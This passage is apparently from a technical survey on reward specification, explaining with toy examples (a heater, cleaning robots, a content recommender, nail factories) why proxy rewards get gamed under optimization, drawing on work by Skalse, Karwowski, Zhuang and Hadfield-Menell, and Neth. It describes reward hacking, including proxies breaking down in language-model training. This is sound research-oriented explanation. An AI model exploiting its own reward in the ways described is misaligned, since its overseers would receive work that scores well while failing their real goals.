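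Caution about risk is also hard to express as a reward. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this caution by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that for γ of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can bend the return in this way across all possible sequences of states and actions. A new reward that ranks the sequences in the same order can only rescale or shift the old return. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the system has already gained, which a reward for the latest step does not reflect.

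Skalse and Abate use the term "modal" for goals such as "always be able to return to the start", which requires the system to remain able to return, whether or not it does. In any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and penalize the rest. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward can express such a goal in every environment, unless the goal doesn't actually depend on how the environment works. For example, a list of safe rooms drawn up for a robot in simulation will be wrong if the robot later meets a door that locks behind it. This limit applies to rewards that depend only on states and actions. A program that rewarded or penalized the robot after checking whether it could still get back would also produce a single number.

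### Adding memory or rejecting the goal

Defenders of scalar reward can answer many of these examples by adding information to the state. If the state records the total reward so far, the reward for each step can be the change in any function of that total, so the state needs only one extra number to account for ordinary caution about risk. For a task with stages, such as fetching a key before opening a door, the state only has to record the current stage. A language model's state already includes the text so far, so a goal about a whole conversation requires no extra memory.

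In other problems, memory can make learning much harder. Abel and colleagues warn that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With two states and two actions, there are about a million histories of ten steps and about a trillion of twenty, so learning about each one separately soon becomes impossible.

Memory also gives the system new policies to choose from. Suppose the heater's owner adds a record of past steps and pays a bonus the first time the heater has done the same thing in both a cold and a warm room. Of the four original rules, only "always on" and "always off" ever earn the bonus, so it would solve the problem if those four were the only options. But each earns it only half the time, because a room that starts warm never gets cold under "always on", and a room that starts cold never gets warm under "always off". A system that can use the record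 can earn the bonus every time by switching on if the room starts cold, switching off if it starts warm, and never changing after that, but it needs the thermometer to do this.

No other reward based on the record would fix this. "Keep" does the same thing as "always off" in a room that starts cold, and the same thing as "always on" in one that starts warm, so any reward that makes both of those rules best must make "keep" best too. The owner cares what the heater would do from either starting point, but the record of a single run covers only one.

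The other common reply is that a goal that breaks the axioms is incoherent, so the designer should give it up. This is convincing for circular preferences, whose holder will pay to end up where they started, but less convincing for incomplete ones. The council might swap the improved library for the park and then the park for the plain library, losing £100 without making any swap it considered bad. But it can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing any swap that would leave it with something worse.

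The independence axiom is also disputed. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite a paradox from the economist Maurice Allais. In a common version, people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies that it is less. Recording which gamble paid out, and how much, doesn't remove the contradiction if utility depends only on the money.

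A defender of scalar reward can call this pattern a mistake, or can say that ending up with nothing is worse for someone who turned down a certain million and give that outcome a lower utility. Similarly, the hospital could count a fair procedure as part of the outcome, so that a dose given after a coin toss is worth more than one given without it. These redescriptions save scalar reward, but they greatly weaken the claim that it can express any coherent goal. If designers may redescribe the outcomes whenever an axiom fails, the axioms exclude almost nothing. The designer also still has to build a state that records the rejected million or the fair toss.

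## The view that an imperfect reward is safe with few options and gameable with many

Suppose a single number can capture the designer's true reward, but the system trains on a somewhat different proxy. We would naturally expect this to do little harm when the system has only a few options and more harm when it has many, since more options mean more ways to raise the proxy without raising the true reward. Skalse and colleagues made this idea precise by asking for which sets of policies a proxy can replace the true reward with no risk of gaming.

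### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Let J₁ be the return under the true reward and J₂ the return under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Changing from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that no change of policy that raises the proxy can lower the true reward. A proxy isn't hackable merely because it gives the same score to two policies of different value, or different scores to two equally good ones.

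Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A "trivial" proxy gives every policy in the set the same return, so changing policies can't raise it. An "equivalent" proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, so for practical purposes it is the true reward. A designer would like something in between, a simpler reward that is still safe to maximize.

Skalse and colleagues chose a definition that ignores how training moves from one policy to the next, because training is hard to predict. In one simulated running task that researchers had studied for years, better-tuned training produced a cartwheeling motion that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. If nobody knows which policies training will reach, a full guarantee has to cover every pair of policies.

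### One dimension and two

Consider a robot that looks after one room and each day either cleans it or leaves it. There is one state and there are two actions, so a single number p, the probability of cleaning, describes the whole policy. If cleaning earns a and leaving earns b, the average daily reward is

b + p(a − b)

and the ranking of policies depends only on whether a − b is positive, negative or zero. Suppose cleaning is truly worth 5 and leaving 0. A proxy that gives 0.1 for cleaning is wildly wrong about the amount, but it still ranks every policy correctly. On a line, a proxy can only get the whole order right, get it exactly backwards or treat all policies alike. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove this for any set of policies whose visit counts lie on one line.

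Adding a third action can make an imperfect proxy gameable. Suppose the robot can leave the room alone, tidy it or scrub it, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3, so they put the actions in the right order. A robot that always tidies earns a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1, while one that tosses a coin each day between leaving the room alone and scrubbing it averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the coin toss to always tidying therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. This can happen because the possible policies now form a triangle instead of a line, and the two rewards increase in slightly different directions across it.

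In general, the visit counts of all policies vary in |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. Each state adds one fewer dimension than it has actions, because the last action's probability follows from the others. The visit counts vary in one dimension for the one-room robot with two actions, two for the toy heater, and 400 for an environment with 100 states and five actions.

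The angle between the two reward directions measures how much the rewards disagree. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) calculate this angle after removing the parts of each reward that cannot affect how it ranks policies, such as a constant added to the reward for every action. They prove that the angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

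The angle between the two rewards also determines how often the proxy is wrong when comparing a policy with one reached by a small step in a random direction. A reward rises along the step if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the step's. The two rewards therefore disagree when the plane perpendicular to the step passes between their directions. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), a work on searching large collections of data, gives the probability of this as θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians. In the example with three actions, the angle is about 22 degrees, so the proxy gets about 12 percent of these comparisons wrong, compared with half at 90 degrees.

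This formula does not depend on the number of dimensions. A proxy 22 degrees off misorders 12 percent of random steps whether there are two dimensions or a million. The number of dimensions does matter when the proxy is chosen at random. In one dimension, a random proxy misorders either every step or none. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so a random proxy misorders nearly half of all steps. But designers don't choose proxies at random, so the formula doesn't show whether their proxies are worse in larger problems.

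### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], and the robot earns the sum for the rooms it cleans. The owner could simplify the instructions by rewarding only the attic, [1, 0, 0], or only the attic and the bedroom, [1, 1, 0].

| What the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] |
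|---|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic half the time, kitchen always | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it scores the attic alone above the other two rooms together. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. To raise this proxy, the robot has to clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true value. Neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true value can't fall overall.

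This reasoning fails once the robot can clean a room with a probability between 0 and 1, as the last row of the table shows. Moving from "attic half the time, kitchen always" to "attic only" raises the proxy from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1, because the robot gains half a room that counts toward the proxy and loses a whole room that doesn't. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is about 35 degrees from the true reward, so about 20 percent of small random changes to the three cleaning probabilities move the proxy and the true reward in opposite directions. For [1, 0, 0], the angle is about 55 degrees and the share is about 30 percent.

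Rounding off the values can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable because any two rooms together are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the proxy scores it lower. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer may safely drop, so in this environment the designer has to check that the proxy doesn't rank any two sets of rooms in the wrong order.

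### Why probabilities remove the middle ground

Skalse and colleagues' first theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an "open" set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it. The set of all policies qualifies. Within such a set, two nontrivial rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other must be equivalent. The proxy can differ from the true reward only by changes such as multiplication by a positive number or the addition of potential-based shaping.

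In the simplest version of the argument, the robot tosses a weighted coin at the start and then sticks to one of two plans. Cleaning everything earns 2 under the proxy [1, 1, 0] and 3 under the true reward, while cleaning nothing earns 0 under both. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both, which is half of the maximum proxy reward but a third of the maximum true reward. If the robot cleans everything with probability 0.4 and otherwise cleans nothing, it earns 0.8 on average under the proxy and 1.2 under the true reward. The coin toss is therefore worse than cleaning only the attic according to the proxy, but better according to the true reward. Any probability between a third and a half gives the same result. More generally, if two rewards are not equivalent but agree on the best and worst policies, some policy must earn different fractions of the two maximums, and the two rewards will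 rank that policy differently against some weighted coin toss between the best and worst.

An ordinary policy can't do this, because it chooses afresh at each step and doesn't remember the toss. In a hallway, picking left or right once and walking on differs from picking again at every step. Skalse and colleagues therefore need a longer proof for ordinary policies, which goes roughly as follows:

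1. Small changes in a policy's action probabilities make small changes in its visit counts, and two policies that take every action with some probability never share the same visit counts. So a set with volume in the space of policies also fills a small ball in the space of visit counts.
2. Take the policy at the centre of the ball. All points with the same true return form a flat surface through the centre, and so do all points with the same proxy return. If the two surfaces differ, they cross at the centre and leave a wedge between them in which the proxy return is higher and the true return lower. The ball reaches into the wedge, so it contains a policy that the proxy misranks.
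3. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same surface. Because returns are linear in the visit counts, the two rewards then rank all policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders. Opposite orders are hackable, so the order is the same.

Suppose the cleaning robot cleans each room half the time. Raising the attic's probability by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 is a change inside the wedge, because it raises the proxy [1, 1, 0] by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1.

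Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, even though training is unlikely to settle on bad ones. The policies within any fixed margin of the best one also contain an open set, and so do policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. The misranked policies can differ substantially in true reward. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen earns the maximum proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 2. A robot that cleans the attic 99 percent of the time and always cleans the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 1.99 but a true reward of 2.99, about 50 percent more than the first.

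The same theorem applies to pass-or-fail scores. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a smooth, bell-shaped true reward and a proxy that replaces the curve with a step. Suppose a program's quality runs from 0 to 10 and a test passes anything from 5 upwards. The test never ranks a worse program above a better one. But a system that always writes programs of quality 5 passes every time, while one that writes a 10 or a 4 with equal chances averages 7 and passes only half the time.

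Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is hackable with respect to everything else its user cares about. They recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before relying on it.

### Finite lists of policies

Skalse and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The list may include every policy that takes a fixed action in each state. The toy heater has four such policies, and an environment with ten states and three actions has 59,049.

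The proof gradually rotates the true reward until it points the opposite way, which reverses every preference between policies. Returns change continuously during the rotation, so two policies must tie before the preference between them reverses. Stopping at the first tie gives a reward that is unhackable, because no preference has reversed yet, but not equivalent to the true reward, because at least two policies that the true reward ranked differently now tie.

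The rotation must avoid passing through a trivial reward, in which all the policies tie at once. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the original theorem missed a condition for this, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, the trivial rewards form a barrier that every rotation has to cross. With only two policies, for example, the first tie is already a tie between all of them. If the visit counts do not lie on one line, the rotation can go around the trivial rewards.

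A designer might want more than an unhackable proxy. A "simplification" is a proxy that only merges policies the true reward distinguishes, and never separates policies it treats as equal. The third theorem gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ. Let T be the number of independent directions among the differences between policies that tie under the true reward. A simplification exists exactly when

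T ≤ D − 2

The reason is that the proxy must keep every existing tie, so it can't respond to any of the T directions. That leaves D − T dimensions in which to rotate the reward. With only one left, the designer can rescale the true reward, reverse it or set it to zero, and none of these is a useful simplification. (Skalse and colleagues state the test with the number of independent visit-count vectors in place of D. This is one too high, and would wrongly promise a simplification for two policies of unequal value.)

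The cleaning robot shows both outcomes. Suppose each of the three rooms is either cleaned or not, and the reward has to be a sum over rooms, so D = 3. With the true reward [1, 1, 1], cleaning any single room ties with cleaning any other. The differences between these tied policies span two directions, so T = 2 and there is no simplification. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable, but it is not a simplification because it gives the attic and the kitchen different values. With the true reward [1, 1.5, 2], no two sets of rooms tie, so T = 0 and a simplification exists, such as the proxy [1, 1, 1].

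The environment determines which policies a designer can merge. Suppose the heater's owner ranks "keep" first, then "always on", "always off" and "flip". The equation that links the four returns allows a simplified reward to merge the two "always" policies, or "keep" with "always on", but no other pair.

The second theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, and finding it this way requires the true reward, which the designer was trying to do without. The range of safe proxies can also narrow as options multiply. Suppose a house has many equally valuable rooms and the robot either cleans each one or doesn't. A proxy that ignores two rooms but rewards a third is hackable, because it scores cleaning the third room alone above cleaning the other two. So a safe proxy can ignore at most one room. That room is a third of the total value in a three-room house but 1 percent in a hundred-room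 house, and the angle between the proxy and the true reward has to shrink from 35 degrees to less than 6. For finite lists, then, the view that more options require a better proxy is partly right.

### How training runs into a boundary

These theorems determine whether a misranked pair exists, but not whether training would move from the better policy to the worse one. Karwowski and colleagues study the path training takes. The visit counts of all policies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that take a fixed action in each state. Maximizing a reward means moving as far as possible in the reward's direction within this solid. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow the path along which the proxy rises fastest.

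Suppose a robot has two rooms to clean. The true reward is 3 for cleaning the attic and 1 for cleaning the kitchen. The proxy reward for the attic is also 3, but the proxy penalizes water use, so its reward for the kitchen is −1. The robot starts by cleaning each room half the time.

| Stage | Attic | Kitchen | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Attic reaches its limit | 1 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
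| End | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the robot moves in the direction of the proxy reward, cleaning the attic more and the kitchen less. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is 37 degrees, and whenever this angle is below 90 degrees, the first stretch of the path also raises the true reward. Then the probability of cleaning the attic reaches 1 and can't rise further. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by moving along the boundary, cleaning the kitchen even less, so the true reward falls.

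In an environment with many faces, the path may turn many times. Each turn can point it further from the proxy's direction, and the true reward may start to fall at any of them. Karwowski and colleagues use this to explain why the true reward is more likely to fall under stronger optimization and less likely to fall when the angle between the two rewards is small. They also derive a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward falls.

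But a boundary doesn't always cause a fall. If the proxy gave 0.2 for the kitchen instead of −1, training would still raise the attic's probability to its limit first, but would then raise the kitchen's to 1 as well. The robot would end with the best possible policy even though the proxy undervalues the kitchen by a factor of five. This proxy is hackable, since it scores cleaning the attic a tenth of the time above always cleaning the kitchen, but training never switches from the second policy to the first.

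Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward falls in generated grid mazes, trees and random environments, the last with 2 to 512 states. They drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random and blended the two in ten proportions to make proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to far from it. They then calculated the policy each proxy would produce as optimization pressure increased. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases.

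This figure shows that gaming needs no special design, but it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because designers choose proxies to resemble the goal and real environments are not random. The figure also includes falls of any size. In follow-up experiments on random environments, the average fall was only about 1 to 3 percent of the range between the worst and best true returns, counting cases with no fall as zero.

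### Does the number of options matter?

Under the theorems, if a system can randomize its actions, imperfect proxies become unsafe at two dimensions, however small the problem is. The toy heater, with two states and two actions, already has two dimensions. Karwowski and colleagues also show true reward rising and then falling in an environment of exactly that size. So the first theorem can't explain why a thermostat works well and a large AI system doesn't, because under it every imperfect proxy is unsafe for both.

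Taken literally, it applies less well to the large system than to the small one. Even a language model with a trillion parameters has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts it might have to continue. The policies it can represent therefore form a thin surface in the space of all policies and contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets of this kind allow a safe simplification. The conclusion probably still holds, by an argument that Bhamidipaty and colleagues use in their proof. If some small adjustment to the parameters raises one return and lowers the other, then a step forwards and a step backwards give two policies that rank in opposite orders under the two rewards. With a trillion parameters to adjust, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for an imperfect proxy to allow no such adjustment.

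Unhackability is also a very strict standard. It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a proxy fails if some policy has a low proxy return but a high true return, even if training would never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is "arguably too strict" and note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to only two policies, the one optimal for the proxy and a reference policy. The proxy is then unhackable unless it ranks those two in the wrong order.

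Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replace the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some ordinary "base" policy encounters. Hacking means ending up with less true reward than that policy earns, as in the later work by Liu and colleagues. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together in normal traffic. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model from human feedback, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation broke down under optimization and the true reward fell below that of the base policy. Gaming is therefore still a problem under this weaker definition, but a proxy no longer fails just because it misranks two policies somewhere.

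A misranking can even speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient training, which gradually shifts probability towards outputs that earn more reward. Suppose a model can give one excellent answer, one mediocre answer and many bad ones. Under the true reward, the mediocre answer may gain probability early at the excellent one's expense, which slows training. Training on a proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer as low as the worst one can then reach a high true reward sooner than training on the true reward.

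Karwowski and colleagues tested most directly whether size matters, varying one property of random environments at a time and measuring the fall in true reward. The number of states had no significant effect, even when they repeated the experiment with larger environments. More actions went with slightly smaller falls (correlation −0.06), while a larger angle between the proxy and the true reward went with larger falls (correlation 0.29). This fits the formula θ/π, in which only the angle matters. The environments were tiny by the standards of modern AI, and the rewards were random, so the experiment can't show whether designers' proxies drift further from their goals as tasks grow. But it gives no support to the idea that a large behaviour space is enough to make a given error more harmful.

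An imperfect reward can also fail badly in a very small problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment with three states: a common state, a final goal and an intermediate goal that is worth nothing in itself. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in the common state. If the proxy gives the intermediate goal just a twentieth of M, the agent earns more proxy reward per step by staying at the intermediate goal forever, so it never pursues the final goal.

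The proxy's error in this example is small compared with M but large compared with what any policy can earn per step. If the error is small enough everywhere, the harm is limited. Suppose the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than c at any step. Then no policy's return changes by more than c/(1 − γ), so choosing a policy because of its higher proxy return can cost at most

2c/(1 − γ)

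in true return. With γ = 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01, the cost is at most 2, while rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to 100. The numbers of states and actions don't appear in this bound either, so a vast behaviour space is harmless if the proxy is nearly right throughout it. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this condition often fails in practice, because realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. A larger behaviour space contains more situations in which the designer could make such an error.

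## The view that rewards fail by leaving out things people value

In the small random environments that Karwowski and colleagues tested, the angle between the proxy and the true reward mattered more than the number of states or actions. One likely source of large errors is omission, where the reward depends on only some of the things the designer cares about. If omission is the main problem, a single number fails on complex tasks because it covers too few of the things people value in them.

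Stuart Russell gave a well-known statement of this view in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

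A system often sacrifices things its reward leaves out, though not always. A robot rewarded for clean floors has no reason to change the colour of the walls, even though the reward ignores wall colour. But it may have a reason to skip the windows, because cleaning them takes time away from the floors.

### Limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model this competition for resources in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A designer cares about L attributes of the world, which correspond to the value dimensions discussed so far, and the true reward rises with each of them. The proxy reward depends on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those. Every attribute has a lowest possible value. A continuous cost function rises with every attribute and must stay within a fixed limit, so the system cannot keep raising all the attributes forever. The model's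 only assumption about how the system searches is that it eventually reaches or approaches the highest feasible proxy reward.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every unrewarded attribute has its lowest possible value there. To see why, suppose an unrewarded attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy reward, and then raise the proxy reward by spending those resources on a rewarded attribute. So the original state couldn't have had the highest proxy reward.

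Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose each attribute has a minimum of zero. The best policy then sets all four to 5, for a total of 20.

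Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designer rewards only those two. The system starts from a chronological feed with high diversity and well-being, at (3, 3, 6, 6). The table shows one possible path, where revenue and engagement rise together while diversity and well-being fall together.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True reward |
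|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Near the end | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare resources, so nothing has to fall. It then trades diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, which raises the true reward until all four are equal. After that, each trade lowers the true reward, which ends up below where it started. The last steps are especially wasteful. Raising revenue and engagement from 7 to 7.1 while diversity and well-being fall from 1 to 0 increases the proxy reward by 1 percent and lowers the true reward by 12 percent.

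Rewarding a different pair of attributes doesn't help, since by symmetry every pair ends with a total of 14.1. Even rewarding three of the four leaves the total at 17.3, below the 18 it started at.

### How the loss depends on coverage

The same calculation works for any number of attributes. Suppose their squares may add up to at most R². If the system divides the resources equally among J attributes, each reaches R/√J, and together they total R√J. The best policy divides the resources among all L attributes and totals R√L. Rewarding only J of them therefore achieves a fraction

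√(J/L)

of the best possible true reward. With one attribute and a reward that covers it, the fraction is 1. If the reward covers one attribute out of 100, the fraction is 0.1. But covering 99 out of 100 still achieves 0.995, and covering 50 out of 100 achieves 0.71, the same as covering two out of four. A large number of value dimensions is therefore harmless in this model if coverage keeps up. It becomes harmful if designers can only ever specify, say, ten criteria, however complex the task is.

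This fraction is also the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The cleaning robot's proxy covered two rooms out of three, and its angle was 35 degrees, which has a cosine of √(2/3), or about 0.82. Omitting value dimensions is one way a proxy can end up at a large angle to the true reward, and the angle grows as coverage falls.

The square root comes from the shape of the resource limit. If the four attributes, rather than their squares, had to add up to at most 20, rewarding two of them would give 10, 10, 0 and 0. The unrewarded attributes would still fall to zero, as the theorem requires, but the total would still be 20, so the designer would lose nothing. But if a feed with no community well-being were worthless however much revenue it made, the designer would lose everything.

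Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the difference by an attribute's sensitivity, roughly how much the true reward rises per unit of resources spent on it. With the limit on squares, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so a unit of resources raises the true reward seven times as much when spent on an attribute at 1 as on one at 7. Neglecting some attributes is harmful when sensitivity falls as an attribute rises, because the system keeps spending resources where another unit adds the least to the true reward.

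The formula also assumes that the system can move resources freely between attributes. A thermostat may cover only one of a household's four concerns, but it can't let mould grow to hold the temperature closer to 20 degrees, because it can only switch the heater on or off. Low coverage is dangerous only when the behaviour space contains ways to exploit it, which may explain why low coverage and a large behaviour space seem to cause trouble together when neither has to on its own.

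A reward can fail even when it includes everything people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent that buys ingredients and cooks meals on a fixed budget. Its reward accurately measures both things the owner cares about, the number of meals and customer satisfaction. But with some exchange rates between the two, the agent gets the most reward by serving as many cheap meals as possible and ignoring satisfaction entirely. The designer therefore needs roughly the right exchange rates as well as a complete list of what people value.

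### Losses without limit

The recommendation example has a worst case, because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases where attributes can fall much further, and it depends on a condition called compactness. For any level u, the set of all states that satisfy the resource limit and have a true reward of at least u, ignoring the lower limits on the attributes, must be closed and bounded. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary. Bounded means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that either breaks the resource limit or has a true reward below u.

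By the theorem, compactness holds if and only if maximizing every incomplete proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low. More exactly, for every level u, every continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it covers, and every unrewarded attribute, there is a threshold for that attribute's lowest possible value. If the lowest possible value is below the threshold, maximizing the proxy drives the true reward to u or less.

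The main step of the proof resembles that of the first theorem. Call a state acceptable if its true reward is at least u. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy reward. From that state, the system can lower the unrewarded attribute and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, which gives a higher proxy reward than any acceptable state has. So the states that maximize the proxy can't be acceptable.

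*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical analysis of this model, gives a simpler example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. The true reward is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If beauty can't fall below 0, maximizing the proxy gives happiness of 4.25 and beauty of 0, for a total of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the system gives up those ten units of beauty to gain only 0.07 units of happiness, and the total drops to about −5.7. With a lower limit of −100, the total would be about −96.

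Compactness can fail if it remains worth giving up other attributes for more of a rewarded one, no matter how much of it there already is. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, the true reward is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses up as much of the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much to the true reward, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes the true reward, whatever the lower limits are.

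Neth makes two objections to explaining proxy gaming with this theorem. The first is that the lower limits may prevent the harm. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2 and neither can fall below 0. Compactness holds, but maximizing happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25, so the proxy does some good. The theorem shows only that the outcome would be terrible if beauty could fall far enough.

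This objection also applies to the recommendation example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute its losses to their second theorem, which requires a cost function that rises with every attribute. But the example squares each attribute, and the square rises with the attribute only above zero. The theorem therefore applies only if the attributes' lower limits are zero or above, and whether the system then does harm depends on where it starts. Starting from (3, 3, 3, 3), rewarding two attributes raises the true reward from 12 to 14.1.

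Neth's second objection is that compactness excludes any true reward that has a worst possible value. If nothing can be worse than u, then every state within the resource limit counts as acceptable. Attributes can fall indefinitely without breaking the resource limit, so the set of acceptable states is unbounded and compactness fails. But proxy gaming doesn't require limitless harm. If we replace x + y with an S-shaped curve of x + y that levels off at 0 and 1, the true reward still ranks every state the same way, and maximizing happiness is still the same mistake. It seems entirely plausible that the true reward for a feed or a piece of software has a worst possible value, so this is a serious objection to the second theorem, though it doesn't affect the first.

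### Balance and the starting point

Neth proposes two other conditions, both of which build on the first theorem:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true reward, at least one unrewarded attribute is above its lowest value.
- Actual Balance: some unrewarded attribute is above its lowest value at the start, and every feasible state in which that attribute has its lowest value is worse than the start.

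Maximizing the proxy sends all unrewarded attributes to their lowest values. Under Minimal Balance, the final state therefore can't be the best one. Under Actual Balance, that state is worse than leaving things alone. Neither condition requires the harm to be unlimited. Actual Balance depends only on how the true reward ranks states, so it still holds if the true reward is transformed, for example by the S-shaped curve.

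The recommendation example satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state sets all four attributes to 5. It also satisfies Actual Balance if the system starts from (3, 3, 6, 6), because the highest possible total without any community well-being is 17.3, which is less than the starting total of 18. If the system starts from (4, 4, 4, 4), Actual Balance fails, but rewarding revenue and engagement would still lower the total from 16 to 14.1. The condition is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary.

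Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. By the first theorem, the neglected attribute will reach its lowest value, and Actual Balance is the condition that any such outcome is worse than the present. The only empirical question is whether the condition holds for a given task. Neth argues that it often does, because the present state of most things is at least somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department that counts publications could probably gain by publishing more papers of slightly lower significance, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all. For each thing the reward omits, a designer can ask whether any result without it could be better than the current situation.

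*Constructing Goodhart*, an essay by John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect starting points of this kind. It uses the old story of Soviet nail factories that had to meet targets for the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. If a factory started with a randomly chosen mould, the mould would be as likely to be too big as too small. If it made giant, useless nails, shrinking it would improve both their number and their size. Maximizing the number of nails from a random start may therefore do no harm for some time.

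But real factories don't start in a random state. Managers quickly adopt any change that improves one measure without hurting another. Once they have made all those changes, the factory is at what economists call a Pareto optimum, where improving one measure means making another worse. From then on, the factory can only make more nails by making them smaller or weaker. This may still be worthwhile at first, for instance if the factory makes too few nails of needlessly high quality, but continued pressure for more nails eventually does net harm.

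A reader of the essay suggested a two-variable version, where the designer wants to maximize x + y on a circle but rewards only x. This is the case J = 1, L = 2 of the √(J/L) formula. Wentworth replied that the interior of the circle matters too. Inside it, raising x improves the true objective, which is why x looked like a good proxy. A designer who tests a reward on a weak system may therefore see proxy and true reward rise together and learn little about what happens at the boundary. For the same reason, we expect early training of a network to improve many qualities at once, and later training to require more trade-offs.

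Wentworth also explains that an incomplete proxy is safe to use for a decision if every effect of the decision on the goal passes through the proxy. Adding machines to the factory affects the value of the output only through the number of nails, so that number is a good guide to how many machines to buy. It is a bad guide to the shape of the mould, which also affects the size of the nails. The condition is less likely to hold when a system controls more things, which is another way a larger behaviour space can make a harmless omission harmful.

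### Teachers and builders

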